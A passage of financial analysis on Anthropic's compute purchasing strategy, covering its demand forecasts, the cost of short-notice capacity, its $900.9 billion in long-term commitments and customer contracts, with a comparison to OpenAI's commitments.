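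Patel thought Anthropic was ordering as if it believed AI was ten years away from producing trillions of dollars of value. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to imagine that the industry's revenue would not reach trillions of dollars before 2030. The newsvendor calculation shows that Anthropic's orders can be consistent with his forecast, but it can't show that he believes it. He also told Patel that Anthropic had not bought enough for the full tenfold growth, which seems hard to reconcile with his remark that it had planned for tenfold growth in 2026.

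Ordering too little capacity had a cost besides lost sales. When demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had under long-term contracts, it bought more at short notice and at much higher prices. It spent $5.0 billion on this in the third quarter, or 29% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Its operating margin, excluding share-based pay and charitable donations, fell from 19% to 15%. Still, a company that can buy extra capacity later, even at a high price, has less reason to order a lot in advance.

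Anthropic has since ordered far more. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), its commitments by November, mostly for computing power, totaled $900.9 billion and ran until 2045, with $70.7 billion due in the year from October 2026. That year's payments are slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's pace. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of the commitments as conditional or cancellable.

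Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It has been offering businesses lower prices in return for minimum spending over several years, which would shift some of the risk to them.

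Even these commitments are sized for much less than tenfold growth. About $452 billion is due before the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. At 67 cents of computing per dollar of revenue, that would support about $160 billion of revenue a year, or 2.3 times the third quarter's pace. OpenAI has less room for error. It has reportedly committed to about $750 billion of computing power by the end of the decade. Spread over four years, that would be nearly four times its current run rate each year. It has $130 billion in cash but expects to use up $45 billion in 2026, so it depends much more on growth resuming soon.
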